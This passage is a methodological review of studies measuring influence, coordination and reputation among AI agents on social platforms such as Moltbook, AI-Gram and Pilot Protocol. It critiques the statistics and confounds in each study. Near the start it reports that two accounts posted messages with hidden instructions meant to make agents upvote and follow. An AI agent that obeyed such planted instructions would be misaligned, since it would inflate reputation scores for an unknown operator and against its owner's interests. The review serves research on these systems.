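Registering an agent on Moltbook takes a single automated request. The security company Wiz gained access to the site's database and found about 1.5 million agents registered to 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each (cited in Tran, 2026, *Lessons from Moltbook*).

Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded instead that there were no bot farms, because they found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents as their owners, nearly all with exactly one agent. The two findings cover different groups, since Wiz counted every registration, while most registered agents never posted and don't appear in the later study. But one person could still own many agents by opening a separate X account for each. Of the linked accounts, 71% had no description and only a default picture.

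Accounts that vote can distort reputation scores more than silent ones, and so can messages that persuade other people's agents to vote. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) found two accounts, probably run by the same operator, that published 5,295 posts offering "Karma for Karma" on 31 January, 4,999 of them within one minute. The same accounts published another 1,884 posts with hidden instructions meant to make agents upvote and follow.

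If such a message works, the votes come from agents with different owners, so a search for Sybil accounts would miss them. 10a Labs did not measure how many agents complied.

### Coordination in MoltGraph

Mukherjee and colleagues built MoltGraph to study coordinated activity. In their main analysis, a coordination episode occurs when at least five different agents act on the same post within ten minutes. They found 5,479 episodes, which on average lasted about four minutes and involved about nine agents. Posts with an episode got about six times as much engagement in their first five days as similar posts without one, and appeared more than three times as often in samples of the feed.

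As Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge, these results don't show that agents conspired. They also don't show that the episodes caused the later attention. Five agents can react to the same post within ten minutes because it is at the top of the feed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that half of all first comments arrived within a minute, so fast reactions are normal on Moltbook. The comparison is also partly circular, because the comments that make up an episode count as early engagement.

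MoltGraph also provides little evidence on coordinated voting. Its definition of an episode includes upvotes, but the data contain 158,924 recorded actions, fewer than the 158,965 posts and comments. The data can therefore include few, if any, individual votes, so the episodes must consist almost entirely of comments.

### Accounts run by the platform

A platform's own accounts can have a large audience without earning it. On Moltbook, the agent ClawdClawderberg appears to have written all five posts in the announcements forum. That forum has about 115,000 subscribers, probably because agents join it by default, while a popular forum about agents has 1,690. The five posts averaged 238 comments each, from only about 34 different agents.

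The other platform accounts are harder to find. MoltGraph links Schlicht's X account to 2,328 of its 11,874 agents, including the ten most discussed. No other X account is linked to more than four agents. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that Schlicht created many agents to maintain and test the site.

Schlicht probably doesn't own all 2,328 agents. The data of Zerhoudi and colleagues include 106,916 different owners for 108,490 profiles, so no single owner could have had more than 1,575 of those agents. Their crawl may have missed some of Schlicht's agents, but it is more likely that Schlicht's name is a placeholder for owners not yet on record.

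If so, one of MoltGraph's checks may be unreliable. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their analysis without the accounts linked to the platform. The number of coordinated posts fell from 5,479 to 2,375, and the increase in early engagement fell from 506% to 365%. They took this to mean that platform accounts had contributed to the effect. But if they identified those accounts by Schlicht's name, they may also have removed many popular agents unconnected to the platform.

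### How to check a score

An owner field alone is not reliable enough to identify platform accounts, so researchers should identify them from what they do, such as posting official announcements, or from a list supplied by the platform.

Researchers can easily find anomalies by comparing scores with activity. An agent's karma should not be much higher than the votes on its posts and comments. If it is, the researcher can look for deleted posts, counting errors or special treatment by the platform before calling the agent influential.

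Grouping accounts by owner limits how much Sybil accounts can distort a reputation score. Suppose three independent reviewers rate an agent 60, 70 and 80, and seven accounts with the same owner all rate it 100. The average is 91. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each owner's influence and using a median or a trimmed average, which ignores the most extreme ratings. A median protects against a few extreme ratings, but used alone here it would raise the score to 100, because the seven accounts are in the majority. Counting them as one reviewer lowers the average to 77.5, and leaving them out lowers it to 70.

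Grouping agents by the account that registered them can also go wrong. One account on Base, associated with the platform Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different owners. Grouping these agents by registrant would treat thousands of separate owners as one.

Finally, researchers can repeat a calculation without the top 0.1% of accounts, which is about 108 accounts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. If the correlation between karma and followers rises sharply, the original result depended on those few accounts. Researchers should report both versions, because the top 0.1% may also include the agents that are truly the most influential.

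## Do highly ranked agents change what other agents do?

An agent with 10,000 followers can rank highly and still have no influence, because its followers may never read its posts. So follower counts, centrality scores and karma are valid measures of influence only if they predict changes in what other agents do. Testing this requires a record of behaviour that could change, such as the topics agents post about, and an estimate of what those agents would have done anyway.

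Shin (2026), in *AI-Gram*, compared rank with later behaviour directly. AI-Gram is a social network where agents post images, and it had 1,007 agents at the time. Shin sorted the images into 90 visual themes, noted which agent posted each theme first and counted the other agents that posted it within 48 hours. Themes first posted by more central agents spread slightly less, the opposite of what we would expect if central agents set trends. The correlation between the first agent's centrality and the theme's spread was −0.21, so centrality accounts for less than 5% of the variation in spread.

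AI-Gram's feed may be part of the reason, because it mixes up to ten randomly chosen posts with those from followed accounts, which gives unknown agents an audience. The counts are also unreliable. In the main analysis, half of the themes spread beyond the first agent, but the figure is at least 70% in a robustness check that includes the main analysis's settings. And an agent counts as having adopted a theme even if it never saw the first image.

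### Two tests of adaptation on Moltbook

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li and colleagues calculated daily PageRank scores and also tested whether Moltbook agents adapt to one another. They used 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments posted up to 8 February. They used a language model to turn each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings. The distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the meanings diverge.

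The first test asks whether agents write more of what earned them votes:

1. Take ten consecutive posts by one agent and the ten that follow.
2. From the first ten, pick the three with the highest scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the three with the lowest.
3. Average the embeddings of each group of three and of each set of ten.
4. Measure how far the agent's average post moved from the low-scoring group, and subtract how far it moved from the high-scoring group. The result is called net progress.

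Suppose an agent's first ten posts are on average 0.20 from both groups, and its next ten are 0.17 from the high-scoring group and 0.24 from the low-scoring one. Net progress is 0.04 − (−0.03) = 0.07, so the agent has moved toward its successful posts.

The first ten posts include both groups, so the next ten will usually be further from each of them, whatever the agent learned. Subtracting one movement from the other cancels most of this effect. As a baseline, Li and colleagues shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. This keeps the texts but breaks their link to the votes. Net progress with the real scores centred on zero and looked almost the same as with the shuffled scores. Comparing posts by word sequences instead of meanings gave the same result.

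In the second test, Li and colleagues checked whether an agent's posts became more similar to another agent's post after it commented on that post. They compared the 20 posts the agent wrote before the comment with the 20 it wrote afterwards. As a baseline, they replaced the post it had commented on with a random one from the same day, in case the whole site had moved toward a topic. The average change was again about zero, and the two distributions largely overlapped.

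Neither test accounts for rank. The votes in the first test come from unknown agents, and the second test averages over all the posts that agents commented on. If only a few top-ranked agents had any influence, that average could still be close to zero. Sorting the comments by the post author's rank would be a simple way to check for this.

Li and colleagues also published 45 posts in which a supposed newcomer asked which accounts to follow, which posts were worth reading or what the community was about. They asked each question in five submolts, with three wordings in each. Only 15 posts drew comments. Five drew comments that mentioned specific accounts or posts, and one drew valid references, which were inconsistent with one another. The researchers conclude that agents on Moltbook have no shared idea of who is influential.

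One usable set of answers is weak evidence for that conclusion. In the same data, 81% of posts had comments, so the low response rate suggests that agents ignored these newcomers. Naming an influential agent is also different from being influenced by it, since an agent can pick up an idea without storing its source.

### Influence that these tests would miss

A short-lived effect would almost disappear in the second test. If a comment made the agent's next post 0.2 more similar to the post it had commented on and left the following 19 unchanged, the average over the 20 posts would rise by only 0.01.

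Some evidence points to such short-lived effects. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, classified nearly 1.5 million Moltbook comments as negative, neutral or positive. Replies to negative posts and comments were negative 29.7% of the time, compared with 19.6% when the researchers shuffled the replies. Part of this difference may come from the subject, because a complaint about spam invites replies that use negative words. The sentiment of a day's posts predicted the next day's comments no better than the same day's, so the researchers found little sign of a delayed effect.

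Both of Li and colleagues' tests are based on the content of posts, so they would miss an agent that persuades others to follow an account, install a program or create a token. The data also leave out some of the most obvious copying, because Li and colleagues removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times in identical form, and their data end the day before the flood of token commands on 9 February. Those commands may have come from owners' scripts rather than from agents imitating one another, but these tests could not have distinguished between the two.

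The tests also cover unusually active agents. The second test uses windows of 20 posts, so it includes only agents with at least 40, while the average author in the data wrote seven or eight. Comments are even more concentrated: nine accounts wrote 40% of them. If those accounts also posted often enough to be included, they could dominate the result, and no agent can move toward tens of thousands of different posts at once.

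An agent's memory also affects how much others can influence it. If an agent answers a post but has no record of it on its next turn, it cannot carry the idea into later posts. AI-Gram's agents work roughly this way because they see only recent activity on each turn. Shin found that their visual style moved no closer to that of their contacts than to that of random agents, and expects agents with lasting memory to be easier to influence. Moltbook's agents may be easier to influence for this reason, since they can store memories.

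Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, came to the opposite conclusion about votes on Moltbook. Among the agents with the most karma, about 60% of posts came after the agent's most upvoted post, which they interpret as a response to reward. But an agent whose most upvoted post came early has more posts after it, whether or not the votes encouraged the agent to keep posting. They also found that 71% of agents wrote posts less similar to their profile description after their most upvoted post. They report no comparison with a randomly chosen post for either result. Similarity to the profile fell over time anyway, and 57% of the posts in their data are token commands, which have little to do with most profiles. Li and colleagues' result is more convincing because they used a shuffled baseline.

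### Experiments that control what agents see

In an experiment, researchers can control what each agent sees and measure its response. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told a small language model, Mistral 7B, how many of the accounts it followed supported a political post, and asked whether it would share the post. They repeated each question 200 times. The model almost never shared a post when few of those accounts supported it, and nearly always did when all of them supported it.

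An agent's chance of sharing a post depended on the number of supporters among its contacts as well as the fraction. With 2 supporters out of 10 contacts, the chance was at most 1%, but with 20 out of 100 it was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. An agent that followed 20 accounts needed about six or seven supporters before it was more likely than not to share, while one that followed 152 needed 12 to 18. A single supporter therefore has less influence on an agent that follows many accounts. This gives some support for using PageRank rather than a plain follower count, because PageRank also gives less weight to a follow from such an agent.

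These agents clearly respond to their peers, but the experiment can't show whether they respond more to prominent ones, because the prompt gave only the number of supporters, not their names. The prompt also told the model to maximise engagement, which may have made the agents more likely to follow their peers.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, tested the effect of network position itself. In their simulations, 10,000 agents met in pairs, and each tried to choose the same word as its partner from two options. The agents chose according to probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted from four language models. Once all the agents had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some with committed agents that always used the other word. They then looked for the smallest number of committed agents that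 made the rest switch in at least half of the runs.

| Where the committed agents were | Share of the population needed (median) |
|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 3% |
| Random agents | 16% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 35% |

These figures are for the network with the most unequal numbers of links. Because the researchers chose the positions, the difference must come from position, not the agents' talent.

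The 300 well-connected agents had about the same effect as the 3,500 poorly connected ones, probably because they took part in about as many meetings in total. Each meeting starts with a randomly chosen link, so an agent with ten times as many links takes part in ten times as many meetings. The average agent had 8.64 links, while the top 2.5% had about 55 each. By a rough calculation from these figures, the committed agents filled about a sixth of all the places in meetings in every row of the table. Passaro and colleagues thus provide good evidence that links matter when agents use them, but this evidence doesn't apply to Moltbook followers that never read an agent's posts.

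Agents may also need to hear an idea from several others before they adopt it. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that beliefs spread further on clustered networks, where an agent's contacts are also connected to one another, than on random ones. This pattern is typical of ideas that need reinforcement from several peers, and that need would limit what one popular agent can achieve alone.

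Adding sources doesn't always make a position more persuasive, though. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026), either one or four accounts argued for a position, while each agent saw the same number of posts. Four accounts did not reliably change opinions more than one account did. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), where agents argued for opposing sides, outcomes depended more on the topic and the model's existing leanings than on which agent did the persuading. The experiment did not fully separate those leanings from the agents' positions in the network.

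### Dividing the credit among follower tiers

Another approach starts with a collective outcome, such as how much attention a topic gets, and divides the credit for it among all accounts. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) did this for 1,671,587 active accounts on the social network Bluesky over two weeks in April 2026. The method is meant for populations of AI agents, but Bluesky's users are mainly people, so the results describe people's accounts.

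Each account has three values, based on its number of followers, its posts on the topic and the replies they received. A formula combines everyone's values into one number for the outcome. The method, called Aumann–Shapley attribution, raises all the values together from a baseline to their actual levels and adds up how much each account's values contribute along the way:

credit(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × the average effect of a small increase in x(i) on the outcome

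Here x(i) is one of account *i*'s three values and b(i) is that value's baseline. The average is over every stage of the increase. An account's total credit is the sum of the credits for its three values, and the credits of all accounts add up to the total change in the outcome.

The answer depended heavily on which accounts the researchers included. For a technology topic, they compared all accounts with samples of 100 drawn from the most visible 5%:

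| Follower tier | Credit, all accounts | Credit, 100 visible accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 3.7% | 11.3% |
| Next 9% | 19.9% | 36.7% |
| Remaining 90% | 76.4% | 52.0% |

Studies that simulate a few dozen prominent agents are likely to overstate how much prominent agents matter in a large population. Suppose the outcome is the sum of all accounts' values, one account has a value of 10 and 90 others have a value of 1. The large account gets 10% of the credit. In a sample of that account and ten others, it gets 50%, although its behaviour is the same. Random samples of 100 accounts had the opposite problem on this topic and gave the top 1% only 0.8% of the credit.

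Even the full calculation does not test whether high rank leads to influence. Follower count is part of the formula, so an account with many followers can get credit for a topic it never posted about. According to the paper, assigning an account a large share of the credit is not a claim about what would have happened without that account.

### Shared models and shared feeds

Field studies have a further problem, because linked agents can behave alike without influencing each other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, give the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's jump may have inspired Ian's, which is contagion. The two may instead have become friends because both love thrills, which is homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to form links. Or both may have jumped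 because the bridge was collapsing, which is a shared external cause.

Joey's past behaviour gives information about how much he loves thrills. Because Joey and Ian are friends, and friends tend to be alike, it also gives information about how much Ian loves thrills, and Ian's love of thrills affects what he does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Ian pays no attention to Joey. Shalizi and Thomas proved that, without strong extra assumptions, no statistical method can use observations alone to separate contagion from homophily based on a hidden trait.

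They also simulated 400 people who chose friends partly by a hidden trait and never influenced one another. In a standard regression, friends' earlier behaviour still helped predict a person's later behaviour. The estimated effect was negative in 4,010 of 5,000 runs, whereas an unbiased method would have given a negative estimate in about half.

For AI agents, the hidden trait could be the language model or the owner's instructions. Two Moltbook agents that run on the same model and have owners interested in crypto are likely to comment on each other's posts and use the same phrases. If the model's developer releases an update, both may change their style in the same week. On AI-Gram, every agent used the same language model and image generator, so several could have arrived at the same theme independently.

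A shared feed can also make it look as if one agent influenced another. Suppose a post about memory reaches the top of Moltbook's feed at 9:55. Agent A's heartbeat activates it at 10:00 and agent B's at 10:20, and both write about memory. Both were reacting to the same post, but B appears to have followed A. If A is always activated first, it will look like a leader every day.

Feeds can also make a whole population more alike. In Usman and Williamson's experiment, 12 agents either saw only a topic or also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the agents' likes. With the feed, their final posts were slightly more similar in wording, by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This influence came from the feed as a whole, but an observer who saw only the final posts could easily credit it to the agent with the most followers.

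Adjusting for each agent's past behaviour does not solve the problem. In *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, Ogburn (2017) describes two runners who become friends because both are injured. Both gain weight from lack of exercise, but one gains it months later and so seems to have been influenced by the other. Their earlier weights would not reveal the injuries. Similarly, two agents that posted about the same things in January may both move to a new subject in February because of their instructions.

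Li and colleagues' second test avoids part of this problem by comparing how similar an agent's writing is to a post before and after the agent comments on it. An agent that has always written about crypto is similar to a crypto post both times, so that lasting similarity cancels out. The effect of a change in the agent's instructions between the two measurements would not cancel out.

Random assignment would control for both hidden traits and shared feeds. Shin proposes picking 40 similar agents and having critics comment on the posts of only 20 of them for a week. To test rank, a platform could hide a top-ranked agent's posts from a random half of its followers, do the same for a low-ranked agent, and compare what the followers do next. Each agent's influence would be the difference in behavior between followers who could see its posts and those who couldn't. The ranking would be informative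 if this difference, added up over all followers, were larger for the top-ranked agent.

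## How is an agent's influence followed over time?

Suppose an agent has 100 followers at the start of a month and 200 at the end, while the total for all agents on the site rises from 10,000 to 40,000. The agent's influence share, its fraction of all followers, falls from 1% to 0.5% even though its follower count doubles. To keep its 1% share, it would have needed 300 of the 30,000 new follows, but it gained only 100.

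An agent's follower count is an upper limit on how many followers could read its posts, and its share of all agents' followers compares it with everyone else. The share can fall even if the agent loses no followers, because thousands of newcomers may have joined and followed one another. To tell whether the agent lost followers or the total number of followers grew, a researcher needs every agent's count at regular dates, the total at each date and the resulting rankings.

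### Concentration and turnover

The simplest measure of concentration is the share held by the top k agents, which is the sum of the k largest influence shares. It ignores how the top agents divide that sum among themselves. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure the concentration of markets, takes this into account by squaring each agent's share s(i):

H = Σ s(i)², summed over all agents

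H is 1 if one agent has everything and 1/*n* if *n* agents have equal shares, so 1/H can be read as an effective number of agents. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) reports that 140 accounts on Moltbook wrote 239 replies, with an H of 0.0150. The replies were therefore about as concentrated as if 66 accounts had each written the same number. The formula works the same way for followers or votes.

Unlike the Gini coefficient, H doesn't depend on how many silent agents a researcher includes. For the four agents with 1, 1, 2 and 6 followers, H is 0.42 with or without the four silent agents.

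Like the Gini coefficient, H and the top agents' share don't show who is at the top. Suppose five agents gain followers over two weeks as follows:

| Agent | New followers, week 1 | New followers, week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| E | 4 | 60 | 64 |

The top agent gets 60% of the new followers in both weeks, and H is 0.415 in both. But the top agent in week 1 is A, and in week 2 it is E. Spearman's rank correlation detects the change. If d(i) is the difference between agent *i*'s two ranks, and there are no ties,

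ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d(i)² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. Here the agents move by 2, 3, 1, 0 and 4 places. The squares of these numbers add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/120 = −0.5.

Survival in the top k is the fraction of one period's top k agents that are also in the next period's top k. In the example, survival in the top two is zero, because C and E replace A and B.

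An agent can also keep its rank while its audience changes. *Structural Exposure and Subsequent Neighborhood Stability in Temporal Networks* (2026) measures this turnover as the share of a point's neighbours across two periods that are present in only one of them. If an agent has 100 commenters in each of two weeks and 20 of them are the same, it has 180 different commenters in total, and 160 of them comment in only one week. Its turnover is 160/180, or 0.89.

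*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) uses "turnover" differently, to mean the fraction of agents whose first post falls in the second half of the observation period. That fraction was 60% in Moltbook's "agents" forum and 40% in "ai-agents". Both forums gained many newcomers, but the same few agents could have led them throughout.

Rank correlations are reliable only with enough agents and enough data per agent. *Beyond Preset Identities* (2026) simulated ten agents chatting in a café and found a correlation of −0.396 between their ranks in the first and last phases. A staff member rose from sixth to first, and the café's owner fell from first to fourth. But with only ten agents, randomly reshuffling the ranks would give a correlation at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time.

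Even with many agents, luck can still determine their ranking if most get only a vote or two a week. Lai and colleagues handled this problem well in their study of how novel Moltbook agents' writing was. They ranked each agent only against others active in the same week, and these ranks had a correlation of about 0.7 from one week to the next. They also checked that agents who ranked high for novelty in one half of their weeks mostly ranked high in the other half. Researchers could do the same with votes or comments.

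### Daily and cumulative graphs

A daily graph contains only the links made that day, while a cumulative graph contains every link made so far. Cumulative graphs make leaders look permanent because old links never expire. In the table above, A came third in week 2 but still leads in total followers, with 70 to E's 64. If an agent got 1,000 comments in its first week and none since, a newcomer getting 100 a day takes ten days to catch up.

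Successive cumulative graphs also overlap almost entirely. If activity is constant, the graphs for days 30 and 31 share about 97% of their comments, so their rankings will agree almost perfectly whatever happened on day 31. Moltbook's activity was far from constant. In a cumulative graph of the 11.25 million comments that Ayan counted over 60 days, 39% would come from 5 February alone.

In daily graphs, by contrast, an agent that posts every other day may drop out of the ranking every other day, even though its audience is stable. Weekly graphs are a reasonable compromise if the weeks don't overlap. Two seven-day windows that start a day apart share six days, which brings back the artificial stability.

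### Changing leaders in the PageRank data

Li and colleagues built daily and cumulative graphs of comments and replies for Moltbook's first twelve days and calculated the combined share of PageRank held by the top 1, 3, 5 and 10 agents. In both kinds of graph, these shares fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low. The leading agents also changed from day to day, and the researchers concluded that Moltbook had no persistent leaders.

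The top ten agents' share of PageRank fell partly because the graph grew. The graph for 28 January has 19 agents, so the top ten must hold at least 10/19 of the PageRank, or 53%. The graph for 4 February has 23,262 agents, and ten average agents would hold only 0.04%. If the top ten held 2% that day, their share would be far below 53% but still 47 times that of ten average agents. A fairer comparison would divide the top ten's share by what ten average agents would hold, or use only the days from 31 January on, when the number of agents ranged from about 6,800 to 23,300.

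Li and colleagues called the leading agents supernodes. To identify them, they sorted each day's PageRank scores and found the largest gap between neighbouring scores. Every agent above the gap was a supernode. Suppose the top five scores are 0.030, 0.021, 0.020, 0.010 and 0.009. The largest gap is between the third and fourth, so there are three supernodes. If the top score rises to 0.032 and the others stay practically the same, the largest gap is now between the first and second, so the second and third agents are no longer supernodes.

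The rule also finds at least one supernode every day unless all the scores are equal, so it can't show that a day had no leader. It usually finds only a few, because when a small number of agents score far above the rest, the largest gap tends to be near the top, however many agents there are. For example, if the second agent has half the top score, the third has a third of the top score, and so on, the rule always picks exactly one agent. Li and colleagues found fewer than ten supernodes every day and took this as a sign that no growing core of dominant agents had formed, but the rule would probably have given a similar number even if such a core had formed.

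Measuring how long agents stay in the top ten or top hundred would be a better test, because the size of the group wouldn't change from day to day. Gaps in the data could still make leaders seem to enter or leave the group. For 5 February, Li and colleagues have 437,684 comments and replies, about a tenth of Ayan's count for that day.

### The advantage of arriving early

Price and colleagues studied the same twelve days and found what looks like the opposite. They divided the 10,191 agents that had posted into four equal cohorts by the date of their first post. The cohorts averaged 1,692, 33, 16 and 1.9 upvotes per agent, from earliest to latest. The median was 21 in the earliest cohort and 1 in the latest. The Gini coefficient was 0.992 for upvotes but only 0.601 for posts, so agents differed much more in the votes they got than in how much they posted.

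The averages depend on some implausible vote totals. One post had 886,840 upvotes, far more than the roughly 130,000 that the three later cohorts received combined. The top score in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, which Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) compiled later, is only 8,014, so many of the early votes were probably counting errors. Without the 16 accounts with the most upvotes, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.992 to 0.837, which still indicates a very unequal distribution. The medians are more trustworthy than the averages, and they are also higher for early arrivals, though by a factor of 21 instead of 884.

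Price and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for time on the platform. They add that the pattern may also have arisen because the first agents had more skilled owners, better posts, some promotion by the site or less competition. The pattern fits preferential attachment, in which agents that already have links attract more, but the data are also consistent with the other explanations.

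### How both results can be true

The two studies measured different kinds of attention. In Price and colleagues' data, the top 1% of accounts received 97% of all upvotes. Comments are spread much more widely, partly because a few very active accounts comment on thousands of posts. In Li and colleagues' data, the ten most commented-on agents received only about 1.9% of all comments and replies. So an agent could receive a large share of the upvotes without ranking high in a PageRank calculated from comments.

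Price and colleagues also compared groups, while Li and colleagues followed individuals. Suppose there are three early agents and three late ones. On each of three days, a different early agent gets 60 comments and the other five get 10 each. The leader changes every day, but the early agents finish with 80 comments each and the late ones with 30. The earliest cohort on Moltbook had about 2,500 agents, so different members of it could have led throughout the twelve days.

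Another difference is that an upvote total accumulates, so an agent keeps it after it stops posting, whereas a daily PageRank depends on that day's comments. This can't be the whole explanation, because the top agents' share also fell in Li and colleagues' cumulative graphs. But an early agent's share shrinks when thousands of others join, even if it stays far ahead of almost all of them, as in the example of the agent that went from 100 to 200 followers.

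Neither study tested whether the individual agents that led early kept attracting attention. A researcher could take the ten agents with the most votes on 31 January and calculate their share of the new votes on each later day. That requires repeated vote counts, but Price and colleagues had only the totals from their crawl.

### Comparing agents at the same age

An agent that joined Moltbook on the first day had twelve days to collect votes before Price and colleagues' data end, while one that joined on the last day had a few hours. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which means the record stops before the outcome is complete. If the earliest cohort had been on the site for nine days on average and the latest for one, and votes arrived at a steady rate, time alone would produce a ninefold difference in votes. Adjusting for that would shrink the ratio of the medians from 21 to about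 2.3, and the ratio of the averages from 884 to 98.

Dividing each agent's votes by its time on the site is a crude correction, because most posts probably get their votes soon after publication. Comparing agents at the same account age is better. A researcher can count the votes each agent received in its first seven days and leave out agents that joined less than seven days before the data ends. But agents of the same age still faced different conditions, because an agent had few rivals and few readers in late January and thousands of both a week later. Ranking each agent against others active in the same week, as Lai and colleagues did for novelty, would reduce this problem.

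A study should measure an agent's age from its first post to a fixed date, not to its last action. In Price and colleagues' data, the median time between an agent's first and last action was 2.48 minutes. If an agent posted twice in two minutes and then collected ten votes over a week, dividing by its active time would give a misleading rate of five votes a minute. Popularity may also keep agents active, if owners keep running the ones that do well. Dividing by active time would then remove part of the advantage the study is trying to measure.

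Measures of how long agents stay active are also affected by censoring. The average lifespan in the same data fell from 85 hours for the first arrivals to 0.7 hours for the last, but agents that arrived in the final twelve hours could be observed for at most twelve hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of 53,809 sufficiently active agents had stopped before the end of their 40-day crawl. They counted an agent as stopped if it did nothing in the last two days, so the figure probably includes some agents that post once a week.

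The same problem affects measurements of how long agents stay at the top, because some are still there when the data end. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early, counts each agent only for as long as its record lasts. Suppose ten agents enter the top ten on various dates, and two drop out after one day. Three others entered the day before the data end, so their records stop after one day. Of the remaining five, one drops out on the second day. The estimated chance of lasting more than two days is 8/10 × 4/5, or 64%. Treating the three incomplete records as dropouts would give 40%, and leaving them out would give 57%.

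The start of an event can also be uncertain. Mukherjee and colleagues sampled Moltbook's feed about every 10.5 hours, so a post could have been visible for almost half a day before they first saw it. At that spacing, their 31 samples cover about 13 days of a 30-day data set. They also describe the concentration of attention as accelerating, but their figure, 29% of engagement for the top 1% of agents, is for the whole period. Showing acceleration takes at least three measurements at different times.

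### A single snapshot

The Pilot Protocol is a network through which AI agents exchange encrypted messages. Before two agents can communicate, both must agree to a trust link. In *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, Calin (2026), whose company runs the network, analysed the 626 agents registered on 11 February 2026. The median agent had five links and the best-connected one had 39. These counts include links from an agent to itself, which 64% of agents had.

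Calin interprets this uneven distribution as consistent with preferential attachment. But the agent could have reached 39 links in many ways. It could have gained one a day for 39 days, gained them all in an hour from an automated script, or had 80 the week before and lost about half. Calin names the lack of history as the study's most significant limitation and suggests recording the time of every new link, which would show whether well-connected agents became well connected early or late and how long links last.

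An agent's address suggests when it registered, because the network assigns addresses in sequence. Converted from hexadecimal, the addresses of the ten best-connected agents run from 763 to 1,001. If lower numbers mean earlier arrival, none of the ten was among the first 700 to register, which is surprising if early arrivals have an advantage. However, the list had only 626 agents, so at least 375 of the first 1,001 addresses were missing. All the listed agents were online, so the registry may remove agents that go offline, and the missing ones could include early agents that had many links.

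Three of the ten best-connected agents have consecutive addresses, 999, 1,000 and 1,001. They may have had the same operator, or one script may have set them up. Calin notes that people deployed some of the agents for testing and that the data don't distinguish these from the rest. If the links were dated, a researcher could at least check whether the three agents gained theirs at the same time.

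### Records that cover months

Researchers now have several months of posts and comments from Moltbook. Gautam and colleagues' archive covers 78 days, Lai and colleagues' data cover nearly five months, and Di Ciocco and colleagues' data cover six months. Posts and comments are dated, so a researcher could calculate each agent's weekly share of comments throughout. These studies were about other topics, such as the novelty of agents' writing and the organisation of submolts.

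Follower counts are harder to reconstruct. Gautam and colleagues' software updates agent profiles, which include karma and follower counts, every 15 minutes by default, but the published archive keeps only the latest version of each profile. Their database also has a table of dated follows, which they have not published because it might reveal which agents share an operator. That table may be incomplete, because Moltbook's API doesn't provide full lists of followers. Saving a dated copy of each profile once a day would be enough to track an agent's follower count and karma.

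The archive's comments are also incomplete. Gautam and colleagues began collecting them on 2 February. Of the posts that Moltbook lists as having comments, only 23.8% have any in the archive. If the collector misses an agent's popular posts one week and captures them the next, the agent's influence will seem to rise suddenly.

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* includes dated follows from Chirper.ai, which are better suited to tracking influence over time, but a researcher must also subtract unfollows. A count based only on follows can never fall, so it would make every leader's position look more lasting than it was.

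On Moltbook, much of the turnover at the top may come from agents leaving rather than being overtaken. Di Ciocco and colleagues grouped agents by the time between their first and last posts, in five-day steps. Groups with spans under two weeks contain tens of thousands of agents, while those with spans of three months or more contain hundreds. On early Reddit, the groups were similar in size across all time spans. An agent that stops posting soon disappears from a weekly comment ranking but keeps its karma and may keep its followers. Studies of turnover should therefore count agents that left separately from those that stayed active but fell in the ranking.

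## How can influence become concentrated when no agent seeks it?

During Moltbook's first twelve days, agents that arrived early collected far more upvotes than agents that arrived late. Preferential attachment, where newcomers favour agents that already have many links, can produce such a gap even among identical agents that don't seek an audience.

### From flowering plants to the web

The idea comes from botany. In 1922 Willis and Yule reported that most genera of flowering plants contain few species while a few contain very many. Yule offered an explanation in 1925. Any species can split in two, so a genus with twice as many species gains new ones twice as fast. Herbert Simon extended the idea in 1955, and *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists city sizes, citations and web links among its later uses. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar pattern in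 how scientists get credit. He called it the Matthew effect, after a Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have.

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, found in 1965 that most papers get few citations and a handful get a great many. He later explained this with a model in which papers with more citations are more likely to be cited again. Few scientists knew of the model. In 1999, Barabási and Albert's *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* proposed nearly the same process for the web, and it became famous as preferential attachment.

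### Price's model with followers

Price's model of citations carries over easily to follower networks, because citations and follows both have a direction. Agents join one at a time, and each newcomer follows m existing agents. Its chance of choosing a particular agent is proportional to k + a, where k is that agent's follower count and a is a constant. Without the constant, no agent could gain its first follower. Agents never unfollow, and they differ only in when they arrive.

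The constant also sets how much of the choice is random. A newcomer effectively picks an agent at random with probability a/(m + a), and otherwise picks in proportion to followers alone. *The Price-Pareto growth model of networks with community structure* (2025) similarly splits gains into "accidental" and "preferential" ones.

The expected number of followers takes four steps to derive:

1. After t arrivals there are t agents and about mt follows, so the sum of k + a over all agents is t(m + a).
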